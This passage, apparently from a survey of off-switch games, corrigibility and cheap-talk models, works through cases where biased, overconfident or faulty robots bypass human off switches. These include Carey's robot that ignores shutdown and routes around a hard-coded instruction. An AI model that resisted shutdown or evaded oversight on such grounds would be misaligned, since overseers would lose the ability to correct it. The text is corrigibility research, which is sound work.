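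The order in which bias and uncertainty shrink therefore matters. The robot eventually waits if its bias goes to zero while its uncertainty stays fixed, but it eventually acts without asking if it becomes certain that the action is good while its bias stays fixed. A robot that knows U exactly has no margin, so with no bias it is indifferent between acting and waiting when U is positive, and with a bias of 0.01 it overrides the human whenever U is between −0.01 and 0.

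This does little damage if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it believes that the standard deviation is 0.1 when an accurate estimate would be 1. With a mean of 1 and a bias of 0.01, it acts at once, and the human loses 0.083 on average, about eight times the bias. With no bias, the same overconfident robot would wait, because it would still assign some probability to harm.

Designers might respond by making the robot less certain. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 when the mean is 2 raises the threshold from 0.37 to 1.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

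Confidence doesn't always lower the threshold. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that an action is worth 10 and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is worth −1,000. The threshold is 1,000, so a bias of 10 has no effect on its choice. But the gain from waiting is only about 1, so the robot would stop asking if each question reduced its payoff by more than that, which means the probability of harm matters as well as the size.

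### When the human makes mistakes

All this assumes that the human never presses the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a prominent off switch would be a bad idea. In the case where the robot's beliefs are normally distributed, they model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. They find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting if the expected harm the human prevents exceeds the expected benefit she blocks by mistake.

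They model a mistaken human as someone who tries to minimize her own payoff, which Benavoli and colleagues call counterintuitive. This doesn't change the arithmetic, because with only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

Even rare mistakes by the traveler can matter. Neth's confident assistant gains only 0.5 by waiting but loses bookings worth 45 on average if she refuses by accident, so it stops waiting once she makes mistakes more than about 1.2% of the time. If she makes them 1% of the time, it still waits when it has no bias, but the bias threshold falls from 5 to about 0.83.

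Neth points out that the assistant would still like to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself, but deferring means giving up the freedom to override her. Neth also argues that allowing for mistakes defeats the purpose of the off-switch approach, which was to make AI systems safe without specifying their goals exactly. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about human preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead.

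Repeated decisions create another difficulty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives an example in which a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it does better by staying on and proposing the good one in the next round, so it disobeys even though its goals match hers. Giving her a third reply, "wait", solves this particular problem because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game.

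### Reserving the switch for serious harm

The threshold also depends on how the human uses the switch. Suppose the traveler commits to refusing only bookings that would harm her by more than 5. The confident assistant then expects a refusal to prevent 7.5 of harm on average, so the threshold rises from 5 to 7.5. An assistant with a commission of 6, which would otherwise book without asking, now waits. Her expected payoff is 40.375, compared with 40 if it bypassed her and 40.5 if she could block every bad booking.

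She has to commit to this in advance, because once the assistant asks, she would rather refuse any booking that is bad for her. As with delegation, she gains by giving up small corrections.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can express how serious their concern is. Thorstad concludes that an AI system that cares about human preferences would often comply, and that theorists who expect it to resist need to defend stronger assumptions about its goals or beliefs. The threshold supports this reasoning for a robot with a small bias, since a catastrophe would far outweigh the bias.

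### Carey's counterexample

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot with a serious error in its code. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximize a human's payoff while learning from her behavior what that payoff is.

The robot chooses between two plans. The safe plan is always worth 1 to the human. The risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. She knows which, and advises the robot before it chooses. A robot that works properly follows her advice.

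There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error, which turns the possible loss of 50 into a gain of 54. A faulty robot therefore values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, and the robot doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong, so it chooses that plan whatever she says.

In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky plan does harm, which reduces the human's expected payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. She can never get more than 2 in the other cases, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does, and it is −1.05 even with the best advice.

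Carey then adds a shutdown instruction, which the human can give after the robot starts the risky plan. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the instruction.

The result changes if programmers hard-code the robot to obey the instruction. The human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected payoff is 0.9.

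This protection fails if the robot can reach the same outcome without passing through the point where the instruction applies. The faulty robot takes that route, so the loss of 50 occurs again in 5% of cases and the human's expected payoff is again negative.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down, and the human gets nothing. A more careful version gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. The robot then has no reason to avoid the button if doing so slightly lowers its reward, but it avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial reward. Because the compensation makes the robot indifferent between shutting down and continuing, an arbitrarily small bias can determine its choice. An unbiased robot that is uncertain about U instead prefers deferring to the human by a positive margin.

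Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, combined with a slight incentive for the robot to keep it, even when the rest of the system contains mistakes. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective for the robot, with strict priority over its task. Because the task reward is bounded, a large enough weight on deference can outweigh any bias in that reward, but the priority still has to be implemented correctly.

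### Why the threshold and the counterexample are compatible

Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't cover the faulty robot because they assume correct beliefs about the human's payoff. The robot's error also exceeds the threshold for obedience. When the risky plan is harmful, the shutdown instruction would prevent a harm of 50, so the robot would still obey if its extra payoff from the plan were below 50. The sign error makes the plan worth 54 to the robot and −50 to the human, a difference of 104, which is more than twice the threshold.

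The error is small only in that it is unlikely. If its probability is q and everything else stays the same, the human's best expected payoff without a hard-coded shutdown is 1.5 − 25.5q. This is 1.5 when q is 0, about 1.25 when q is 1%, and negative only when q exceeds about 5.9%. So if the possible loss stays at 50, her payoff approaches its value under perfect alignment as errors become rarer.

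That no longer holds if the possible loss grows as the error becomes rarer. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sign error and a possible loss of 5,000, her expected payoff is about −1, almost the same as in Carey's example. The same problem arose for an operator who delegates to a robot with a small chance of a very large bias.

An AI system may also seek out the situations in which its goals are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railroad controller that sets two switches, giving four possible settings. Its values match the humans' for three of them. The fourth makes two trains crash, which is worth 0 to the humans and 1 to the controller. The best of the other three is worth 0.9 to both, so the controller chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a mistake about just one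 could have the same effect.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous values. No matter how small the tolerated disagreement is or how rarely random tests would find a larger one, some set of values passes the test and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst possible outcome. They stress that they show only that such values exist, and they don't expect the most natural near-matches to have this form.

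An off switch wouldn't necessarily stop the controller. Suppose the humans would refuse the crash and use the best setting instead, which would save them 0.9. The controller overvalues the crash by 1, which is more than 0.9, so it would bypass them if it could.

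## 2018: Cases in which a vanishing disagreement still ruins communication

The theorems showing that the best equilibrium approaches full revelation assume that payoffs are smooth and both parties know the bias. In 2018, economists dropped these assumptions one at a time and found cases in which communication can fail badly no matter how small the bias is.

### Parties who weigh errors differently

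Dilmé (2018), in *Skewed Information Transmission*, considers a sender and a receiver who want the same action in every state but disagree about how bad it is to overshoot or undershoot it. Suppose the operator loses 0.10 whether the speed is 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. The robot also loses 0.10 if the speed is 0.10 too low, but only 0.05 if it is 0.10 too high. As the speed rises, each payoff climbs in a straight line to a peak at θ and then falls in a straight line. The peak is therefore a sharp corner, or kink, whereas a quadratic payoff has a rounded top.

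The bias is zero, so full revelation is an equilibrium. But suppose the robot reports only which interval contains the state. Let two neighboring cells have lengths ℓ and m, with the longer one on top. The operator's best speed is still the midpoint of each cell. At the boundary, the lower report leads to a speed that is ℓ/2 too low, and the upper report leads to one that is m/2 too high. The robot gives the second error half the weight, so it is indifferent when

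ℓ/2 = (1/2) × (m/2), which gives m = 2ℓ.

Each cell, whatever its length, is therefore twice as long as the one below it. In the uniform–quadratic model, neighboring cells instead differ in length by 4b, which goes to zero with the bias.

The general rule needs one number for each party. Let r be the operator's loss from a speed that is slightly too high, divided by her loss from one that is too low by the same amount, and let s be the same ratio for the robot. The operator sets a speed that is rℓ/(1 + r) below the top of the lower cell and m/(1 + r) above the bottom of the upper one. The robot is indifferent at the boundary if

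rℓ/(1 + r) = sm/(1 + r), which gives m = ℓ/κ, where κ = s/r.

In the example, r is 1 and s is 1/2, so κ is 1/2. If κ is above 1, the cells get longer toward the bottom of the range instead.

When κ is below 1, the top cell is the widest. If its length is L, the cells below it have lengths κL, κ²L and so on. With N cells, the lengths add up to L(1 − κᴺ)/(1 − κ), which must equal 1. So

L = (1 − κ)/(1 − κᴺ), which is always greater than 1 − κ.

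With κ = 1/2, the top cell covers more than half the range in any equilibrium with finitely many cells. There is also an equilibrium with infinitely many cells, with boundaries at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in which the top cell covers exactly half. The table compares the operator's average error in these equilibria with the average error if the cells were equal in size.

| Number of cells | Longest cell when κ = 1/2 | Operator's average error | Average error with equal cells |
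|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| Infinitely many | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0 |

Going from five cells to infinitely many barely helps the operator, because the new cells are all crowded together at the bottom.

Dilmé shows that, for any fixed number of messages, both parties would do best with equal cells. They would disagree only about the speed that should follow each message. But the robot wouldn't keep to equal cells. With ten cells, a robot whose shelf was in the top sixth of any cell except the highest would report the next cell up, because it would rather go too fast by some amount than too slow by a slightly smaller amount.

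### Adding a small bias or a noisy sensor

Full revelation remains an equilibrium in this example only because the robot gets exactly its ideal speed in every state. Dilmé adds a small bias by making the robot's ideal speed (1 + ε)θ, so that it wants to exceed the shelf's strength by a small percentage. Exact reports then fail for the usual reason, and every equilibrium consists of cells. The table gives the longest cell in the equilibrium with infinitely many cells, which is shorter than the longest cell in any equilibrium with finitely many.

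| How far the robot's ideal speed exceeds the shelf's strength | Longest cell if both weigh errors equally (κ = 1) | Longest cell if κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.463 | 0.657 |
| 1% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.503 |
| Limit as the bias goes to zero | 0 | 0.500 |

When the parties weigh errors differently, the best equilibrium therefore changes discontinuously at zero bias. The operator can learn the state exactly if the bias is zero, but with even the slightest upward bias, she gets the same report for every shelf in the stronger half. In the uniform–quadratic model, by contrast, every equilibrium at zero bias is the limit of equilibria at small positive biases.

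A noisy sensor has the same effect, even if the parties agree about every state. Suppose the robot's reading can be off by up to 0.003 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Given a reading of 0.500, the operator wants a speed of 0.500. The robot would rather risk going too fast than too slow, so it wants 0.501, and the noise has created a bias of 0.001.

Averaging over the sensor's possible errors also rounds off the kink, so the payoffs now satisfy the smoothness conditions of Crawford and Sobel's model. Communication is still imprecise, because the rounding extends only 0.003 to either side of the reading. When cells are much longer than that, the speeds the robot compares at a boundary are outside the rounded part, so each cell is still about twice as long as the one below it. Dilmé proves that as the noise goes to zero, the equilibria approach those made up of cells, and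 none approaches full revelation.

The direction of the bias matters too. Suppose the robot still minds slowness twice as much as excess speed, but its ideal is 1/600 below the operator's in every state. Then there is an equilibrium with 100 equal cells. At each boundary, the robot's lower ideal favors the lower report by exactly enough to offset its greater dislike of going too slowly. More generally, a downward bias of 1/(6N) allows N equal cells, each six times as long as the bias. If an engineer removed the 1/600 bias from a robot with a slightly noisy sensor, the longest cell would grow from 0.01 to about half the range.

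### Why smooth payoffs prevent this

In the convergence proofs, short neighboring cells are nearly equal in length because a smooth payoff is almost symmetric near its peak. At a kink, the payoff weights errors in the two directions differently, and that difference stays the same however small the errors are.

Dilmé shows that a difference at a single state is enough. If the parties' ratios r and s differ there, they also differ in nearby states, because the slopes on each side of the kink change continuously. If all cells were very short, their lengths near that state would shrink geometrically in one direction. If κ = 1/2, a cell of length 0.01 and all the cells below it would cover at most 0.02 in total. The cells would pile up at a point inside the range, and a robot at that point could get almost exactly its ideal speed from one side but not from the other, so it wouldn't be indifferent.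 Some cell must therefore remain long.

Kinks in the payoffs do not ruin communication if the parties share them. In the table above, the payoffs for κ = 1 have kinks, but the cells still become short as the bias shrinks. In *Communication between unbiased agents* (2023), Dilmé shows that when two parties have no bias, communication approaches full revelation as they use more messages if and only if both put the same relative weight on small upward and downward errors.

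Such differences can arise from ordinary costs. In one of Dilmé's examples, a sales expert reports demand to a production manager, who decides how much to make, and the two share the profit equally. Suppose each unit sells for 1 and needs materials worth 1/3, and the manager alone also puts in effort worth 1/12 per unit. Both want output to equal demand, but the expert loses 1/3 on each unit of unmet demand and 1/6 on each unsold unit, while the manager loses 1/4 in both cases. So κ is 1/2, and even a little unshared effort can lead the expert to send the same report for every level of demand in the top half of the range.

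Whether this breaks the limit depends on how we measure misalignment. The bias measures only the gap between the two parties' ideal actions, and Dilmé acknowledges that it may be the wrong measure here. With κ = 1/2, the robot and the operator have different payoffs even at zero bias, so they aren't in a common-payoff game. If their payoffs became identical as the bias went to zero, κ would go to 1 and the longest cell in the example would shrink to nothing. At κ = 0.99, the lower bound on its length is only 0.01.

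The off-switch results assume identical payoffs, so they exclude this kind of disagreement. But a developer could miss it by testing only whether an AI system chooses the right action when given the state. A system with this disagreement would pass every such test and still weigh one type of error more heavily than its user does.

### When the parties don't know each other's estimate of the bias

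Miura and Yamashita keep the smooth quadratic payoffs but assume that only the bounds on the bias, −ε and ε, are common knowledge. Their main theorem also lets the state and the action be any real number.

Miura and Yamashita build up the possible beliefs in levels. At level 0, the robot has no bias, the operator is sure of this, and each is sure that the other is also at level 0. They assume that a robot and operator at level 0 communicate perfectly, so the robot reports θ and the operator takes the report literally.

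A level-1 robot may have a bias, and it believes it faces a level-0 operator. If its bias is 0.01 and θ is 0.50, it reports 0.51. A level-1 operator believes she faces such a robot, so she subtracts the bias she thinks it has. A level-2 robot expects this and adds her deduction to its own bias. A level-2 operator then deducts more, and so on. The table shows this process when ε is 0.01, θ is 0.50 and everyone from level 1 upward believes the bias is 0.01.

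| Level | What the robot expects the operator to subtract | Robot's report | What an operator at this level subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A robot and an operator at the same level understand each other, and the operator sets 0.50. But if a level-50 robot is paired with a level-0 operator, she takes its report of 1.00 literally. If a level-0 robot reports 0.50 to a level-50 operator, she sets the speed to zero. In both mismatched cases, the robot and operator know that their ideal speeds differ by at most 0.01.

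Since the levels go on without end, the errors have no upper limit. By the theorem, for every positive ε, however small, there are beliefs for which an equilibrium exists where the parties communicate perfectly whenever they commonly believe that the bias is zero. In every such equilibrium, any action can occur in any state. This result depends largely on the assumption of perfect communication at level 0, because it fixes what the messages mean there, and each higher level then has only one best response to the level below.

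Every operator still responds to the report, raising the speed by 0.10 when the report rises by 0.10, so this isn't babbling. Communication fails because different operators subtract different amounts from the same report.

### How the two kinds of doubt reinforce each other

As with the recommendation letter, exaggeration leads to discounting, which leads to more exaggeration. This happens only if operators differ in how they interpret the same message and robots differ in the reactions they expect to it.

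If either kind of disagreement is missing, the process stops. Suppose all operators respond to a given report in the same way. Robots then don't need to guess which operator they face, so their reports depend only on the sum of θ and their own bias, which is within ε of θ. Miura and Yamashita prove that the possible actions in each state are then bounded. If the distribution of states is also well behaved, then outside a small share of extreme states, the average gap between the highest and lowest possible actions goes to zero with ε.

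An uncertain bias alone therefore does not cause this failure. If both parties agree on the probability of every combination of state and bias, all operators draw the same conclusion from a report. This is true of Ottaviani's robot, which is equally likely to want to go too fast or too slow, as long as the operator knows the odds and the robot knows that she does.

Doubts about language also seem to do less harm than doubts about motives. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, Blume and Board (2013) study parties with common interests who are unsure what the others know about the available messages. They find that this uncertainty can lead to poor use of language but has a negligible effect on expected payoffs.

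### How much the result depends on special beliefs

Miura and Yamashita's theorem covers which actions are possible, not how probable they are. In their construction, each party is certain of the other's level, and communication fails only when a party is wrong about this. The parties needn't agree beforehand on how likely each level is, so there may be no agreed answer to how often a level-50 robot meets a level-0 operator.

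Each level can add at most ε to the robot's exaggeration or the operator's deduction. If nobody's beliefs went beyond level 10, the speed could be at most 20ε from θ, and this error would vanish with ε. The theorem therefore relies on ever longer chains of beliefs about beliefs to get errors of a fixed size from an ever smaller bias. These levels describe what the parties believe about the bias, not how well they reason, but the experiments in which people followed only a few steps of exaggeration and discounting give some reason to doubt that such long chains are common.

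Miura and Yamashita also have a weaker result for parties who do start from shared probabilities. Most operators who face a biased robot know its bias, but a few take its reports literally. A robot with bias d assigns probability p to meeting one of these few. Operators who know its bias subtract any exaggeration they expect, so the robot can raise the average speed only through the literal ones. To raise it by d, the robot exaggerates by d/p.

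With ε = 0.1, p is about 1 in 900, so a robot with a bias of 0.1 exaggerates by 90. A biased robot meets a literal operator in only 1 of 1,000 pairs, but the operator's expected squared error is 2.7. With ε = 0.01, this happens in one pair in a million, but the error can reach 9,900, so the expected squared error rises to about 33. The operator's expected loss therefore goes to infinity as the largest possible bias goes to zero.

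This result requires a state that is equally likely to be anywhere on an infinite line, which no ordinary probability distribution allows. Miura and Yamashita call the exercise suggestive, and show only that one such equilibrium exists. The size of the loss also depends on the unlimited range. If misunderstandings were just as rare but the speed had to be between 0 and 1, the expected squared error would be at most 0.001 when ε is 0.1, and 0.000001 when ε is 0.01.

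Miura and Yamashita mention a result similar to their main theorem, but slightly weaker, for bounded states and actions. They also extend the theorem to other smooth payoffs, provided that every action is the sender's ideal in some state. Without this condition, the set of possible actions may be bounded. A robot arm with a top speed therefore can't make errors of unlimited size, but it can still make large errors within its range if the chains of beliefs are long enough.

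The standard model also assumes that the receiver has no private information. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* examines a model with finitely many states in which she has some. She can generally learn less from the sender when she knows more. If she is as well informed as the sender, an arbitrarily small bias prevents all communication, even though the sender would still reveal everything under a small bias if she knew nothing.

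### A small cost that makes reports more precise

A small change to the model can also make communication nearly perfect while the disagreement stays fixed. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) studies a sender who incurs a cost for departing from a private reference point, or anchor, such as the output of an internal model. At zero cost, this is ordinary cheap talk, and a biased sender reveals only which interval the state lies in. But with a small positive cost, there can be equilibria close to full revelation. The sender exaggerates enormously, which stretches the scale of its reports until differences between states far outweigh the noise in its anchor. In an example with normal distributions, suppose the state and the anchor's noise both have a variance of 1. Cutting the cost parameter from 1 to 0.01 reduces the variance of the receiver's remaining uncertainty from about 0.28 to 0.0001,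 whatever the bias. But unless the bias is zero, the sender's expected loss in this example grows without limit as the cost parameter goes to zero. The general result depends on an added assumption about how the receiver responds as the cost vanishes. Bertomeu also finds that when the bias is small enough and the cost stays fixed, both parties prefer cheap talk alone to a combination of a costless label and an anchored number, because adding the number makes the labels coarser.

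## 2024 to 2025: Off-switch games in which the AI has private information and can send messages

Garber and colleagues keep the common payoff of the original off-switch game but let the human and the AI each see part of the state. If the AI waits, the human decides whether to permit or stop the action based on what she has seen. Waiting carries no penalty, the game lasts one round, and both players know the rules.

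### The File Deletion game

In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Both parties receive 0 if the code doesn't run and the payoff in the table if it does.

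| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits and can't send messages. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she permits it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when it has modern code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the highest possible without messages. So an AI whose payoff is exactly the user's bypasses the off switch half the time. This makes the user better off because, if the AI waited when it had legacy code, she would stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and let it run on version 2.0, where it fails.

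Waiting also becomes a signal, because an AI that waits only with modern code reveals that its code is modern. Waiting could equally well signal legacy code, if the AI waits with legacy code and shuts down with modern code. A user who understands this policy permits the code only on version 1.0. The expected payoff is then only 3/4, but neither party gains by changing its policy alone. Garber and colleagues consider only optimal policy pairs, which excludes this equilibrium.

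### More information and less deference

If the human has seen everything relevant that the AI has seen, some optimal policy pair has the AI always defer to the human by waiting. This result covers the original off-switch game and holds even if the human doesn't know the whole state. If instead the AI has seen everything relevant that the human has seen, some optimal pair has the AI never wait.

The AI can wait less when the human knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit does best with an AI that always waits, for a payoff of 1. If she sees the whole version number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI runs one of its two types of code without asking. The AI can also wait less when it knows less itself. In another example, an AI that fixes bugs waits two times in three when it can tell whether there are few, some or many, but only one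 time in three when it can't tell "some" from "many".

Under optimal play, better information never lowers the payoff, so the human can gain from it even as the AI defers less. But better information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI's decision to wait implies, as the operator does in Tong's example. Garber and colleagues describe a case in which letting such a human see more lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3.

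Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses the switch only when doing so maximizes the human's payoff may still be doing something wrong, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They also show that optimal pairs can be hard to find. They prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method solves every case.

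### Adding messages

Garber and colleagues then let each party send one message before anyone acts. In the File Deletion game, the AI can say which type of code it has and wait. The user permits the code only if it works on her version, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible.

This is an example of the earlier result that if the AI can report everything it has seen, it can always defer under optimal play. But if the human can report everything she has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never defers.

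| Arrangement in the File Deletion game | Expected payoff | How often the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, AI always waits | 1 | Always |
| No messages, optimal policies | 7/4 | Half the time |
| AI reports the code type, user decides | 2 | Always |
| User reports the version, AI decides | 2 | Never |

When the AI can't report everything, an extra message can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues give an example, but with their payoffs, always waiting does as well as the policy they describe as optimal. Slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie. The adjusted payoffs below are rescaled to whole numbers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

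| | AI sees X | AI sees Y | AI sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Human sees 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Human sees 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Human sees 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With only one message, the AI can't communicate anything by sending it.

| Messages the AI can send | Optimal policy for the AI | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always wait | 5.00 |
| 2 | Report X or Y and wait, but act at once on Z | 6.58 |
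| 3 | Report everything and wait | 6.92 |

With only two messages, the AI can't report each of its three observations separately. If it used the same message for Y and Z, the expected payoff would be 5/12 lower than under full reporting. Acting immediately when it observes Z lowers the payoff by only 4/12, so the AI bypasses the human in that case. When Garber and colleagues make Z more common, giving the AI one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

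They also show that preventing the human from sending messages can make the AI defer less. In their example, the AI waits 40% of the time if the human can send one of two messages and 20% of the time if she can't send any.

### Adding a bias to the File Deletion game

Garber and colleagues assume that the AI and the user have identical payoffs, but a direct calculation shows how a bias would change their example. Suppose the AI receives an extra b whenever the code runs, and everything else stays the same. The user believes the AI's report and permits only code that works on her version.

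| Code the AI has | AI's payoff from reporting truthfully and waiting | AI's payoff from running the code at once | AI waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | (3 + b)/2 | 1 + b | b ≤ 1 |
| Modern | (5 + b)/2 | b | b ≤ 5 |

Lying doesn't help the AI at any bias. If the AI called legacy code modern, the user would permit the code only on version 2.0, where it fails, and the AI's payoff would fall by 2. Calling modern code legacy would lower the AI's payoff by 5. Truthful reporting with deference therefore remains an equilibrium for every b from 0 to 1, and the user still gets 2.

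When b is above 1, the AI prefers to run legacy code on either version, so it runs it immediately. Changing what the messages mean can't prevent this. The user's payoff falls to 7/4, the same as without messages. When b is above 5, the AI also runs modern code immediately, and her payoff falls to 1/2.

The thresholds of 1 and 5 are the harms that the user prevents by stopping each type of code from running on the wrong version. As in the original off-switch game, the AI waits if its bias is below the average harm that the human would prevent. Here that average depends on what the AI has seen, so the arrangement works only if the bias is below the smallest average.

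As in the original game, a bias against acting can make the AI shut itself down instead of asking. In this example, the AI does this when it has legacy code if running any code lowers its payoff by more than 3. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this behavior as part of the shutdown problem, requiring that an AI neither block its own shutdown nor force it.

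Nayebi's design ranks truthfulness and deference above the task. If the AI can send messages, following these priorities would give the user a payoff of 2 in the File Deletion game, whatever the bias in the AI's task reward. If it can't, always waiting would give her only 1 instead of 7/4.

In Tong's warehouse example, a small bias matters much less than which equilibrium the parties play. Suppose the robot gets an extra b whenever the grasp goes ahead. If the operator treats a question as a warning, then when the shelf is broken, asking gives the robot −100 and going ahead gives it −840 + b, so it asks as long as b is at most 740. But for every b ≥ 0 there is also an equilibrium in which the robot stays silent and the operator would ignore a question. With no information from the robot, she doesn't intervene, because she puts the chance of a broken shelf at 30% and would intervene only above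 about 34%. Tong shows that repeated rounds can resolve this problem, because the operator learns from outcomes and a question in one round can change her response in the next.

### Why a small bias does no harm here

In the uniform–quadratic model, any positive bias makes exact reports impossible. The File Deletion game avoids this because it has only two types of code. A biased sender would like to exaggerate slightly, but it can only lie by claiming to have the other type, which is a larger exaggeration than it wants.

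The same is true of speeds if the possible states are a distance d apart. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium for any bias up to d/2, as in Wolitzky's four-state example.

Whether the robot tells the truth under a small bias b thus depends on how b compares with the grid spacing d. If we fix d and shrink b, the robot eventually tells the exact truth and the operator loses nothing. If we fix b and shrink d, truth-telling fails once d is below 2b, and the reports approach the intervals of the continuous model, with a loss of about b/3.

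The loss goes to zero in either order with quadratic payoffs, but not with the kinked payoffs that Dilmé studied. If the robot's payoff falls twice as steeply for going too slowly as for going too fast, truth-telling remains an equilibrium on the grid for biases up to d/3.

| Payoffs | Shrink the bias to zero, then refine the grid | Refine the grid, then shrink the bias to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Exact truth, no loss | Intervals that shrink to nothing, loss goes to zero |
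| Kinked, with different weights on errors | Exact truth, no loss | One interval still covers half the range, average error stays at about 0.083 or more |

The states are widely separated when an AI chooses between two kinds of code, but usually not when a robot measures a shelf, even though the robot's sensor has finite precision. A 16-bit sensor divides the range into 65,536 steps, so the robot would report truthfully only if its bias were below about 0.000008. For a bias of 0.01, the continuous model is the better approximation.

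### Yes-or-no decisions

An off switch also gives the human only two options, which can reduce her loss from the AI's bias even when the state is continuous. In the earlier example of a grasp that the operator could only permit or stop, her loss was b²/2. More generally, the loss is roughly proportional to b² for small b if the human has no private information and still does best to follow the AI's advice. She needs to know only whether the action's value to her, u, is positive, as *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) notes about decisions of this type. A bias of b lowers the AI's cutoff from 0 to −b, so its advice is wrong only when u is between −b and 0. If f is the probability density of u near zero, this happens with probability about fb, and she then loses b/2 on average, so her expected loss is about fb²/2.

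This favorable rate can disappear if the operator also has private information, as in Garber and colleagues' game. Suppose a grasp is worth x + y to her. The robot knows x, which reflects the strength of the shelf and is uniform between 0 and 1. The operator knows y, which reflects the urgency of the order and is uniform between −2 and 1. After hearing the robot's report, she permits the grasp if y plus her estimate of x is positive. A higher estimate makes her permit more grasps, and a robot with a bias of b wants her estimate to be x + b.

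Averaging over y, the human's loss from a wrong estimate is (estimate − x)²/6, and the robot's is (estimate − x − b)²/6. These are the payoffs of the uniform–quadratic model divided by 6, so the robot's reports again reveal only which interval contains x. In the most informative equilibrium, her loss is about b/18. When the bias is small, the robot still waits in every state, because acting at once or shutting down would be worse for it. So an AI can leave the human in full control of the off switch and still give her only vague information about when to use it.

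### Making the human the sender

In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the human is the sender and reports her preferences to the robot. In their example, she says which amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot starts with a probability distribution over her possible preferences and updates it after each comparison. It then decides what to do about a new recipe.

As in the original game, deferring is always optimal if the human makes no errors and the robot is uncertain about her preferences. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

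Benavoli and colleagues also consider messages that reduce the human's payoff. Deferring requires one more message, so a robot that already knows her preferences never defers, however small the reduction. If messages don't reduce her payoff and she makes no errors, this robot is indifferent between deferring and its best alternative. The result is therefore discontinuous at zero reduction, although the human's and robot's payoffs remain identical.

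Their robot has no bias, so the human has no strategic reason to mislead it. A biased robot could give her one. Suppose the traveler from the earlier hotel example, whose value for the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, has an assistant that gets a commission of 2. If she truthfully reports a value of −1, the assistant books the hotel because the booking is worth 1 to it. She would do better to report −10, so exact reports can't be an equilibrium.

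A plain "no" still works, because the assistant infers from it that the booking would harm the human by 20 on average, far more than the commission. She can rely on "yes" and "no" for commissions up to 20, the same threshold as in the original off-switch game. Here the human protects herself by withholding exactly how much she dislikes an option, since a biased robot could use that information to work out when it would profit from ignoring her.

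Benavoli and colleagues assume that both parties know the robot's initial distribution over her preferences. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in real applications.

### Replacing the common payoff with a potential

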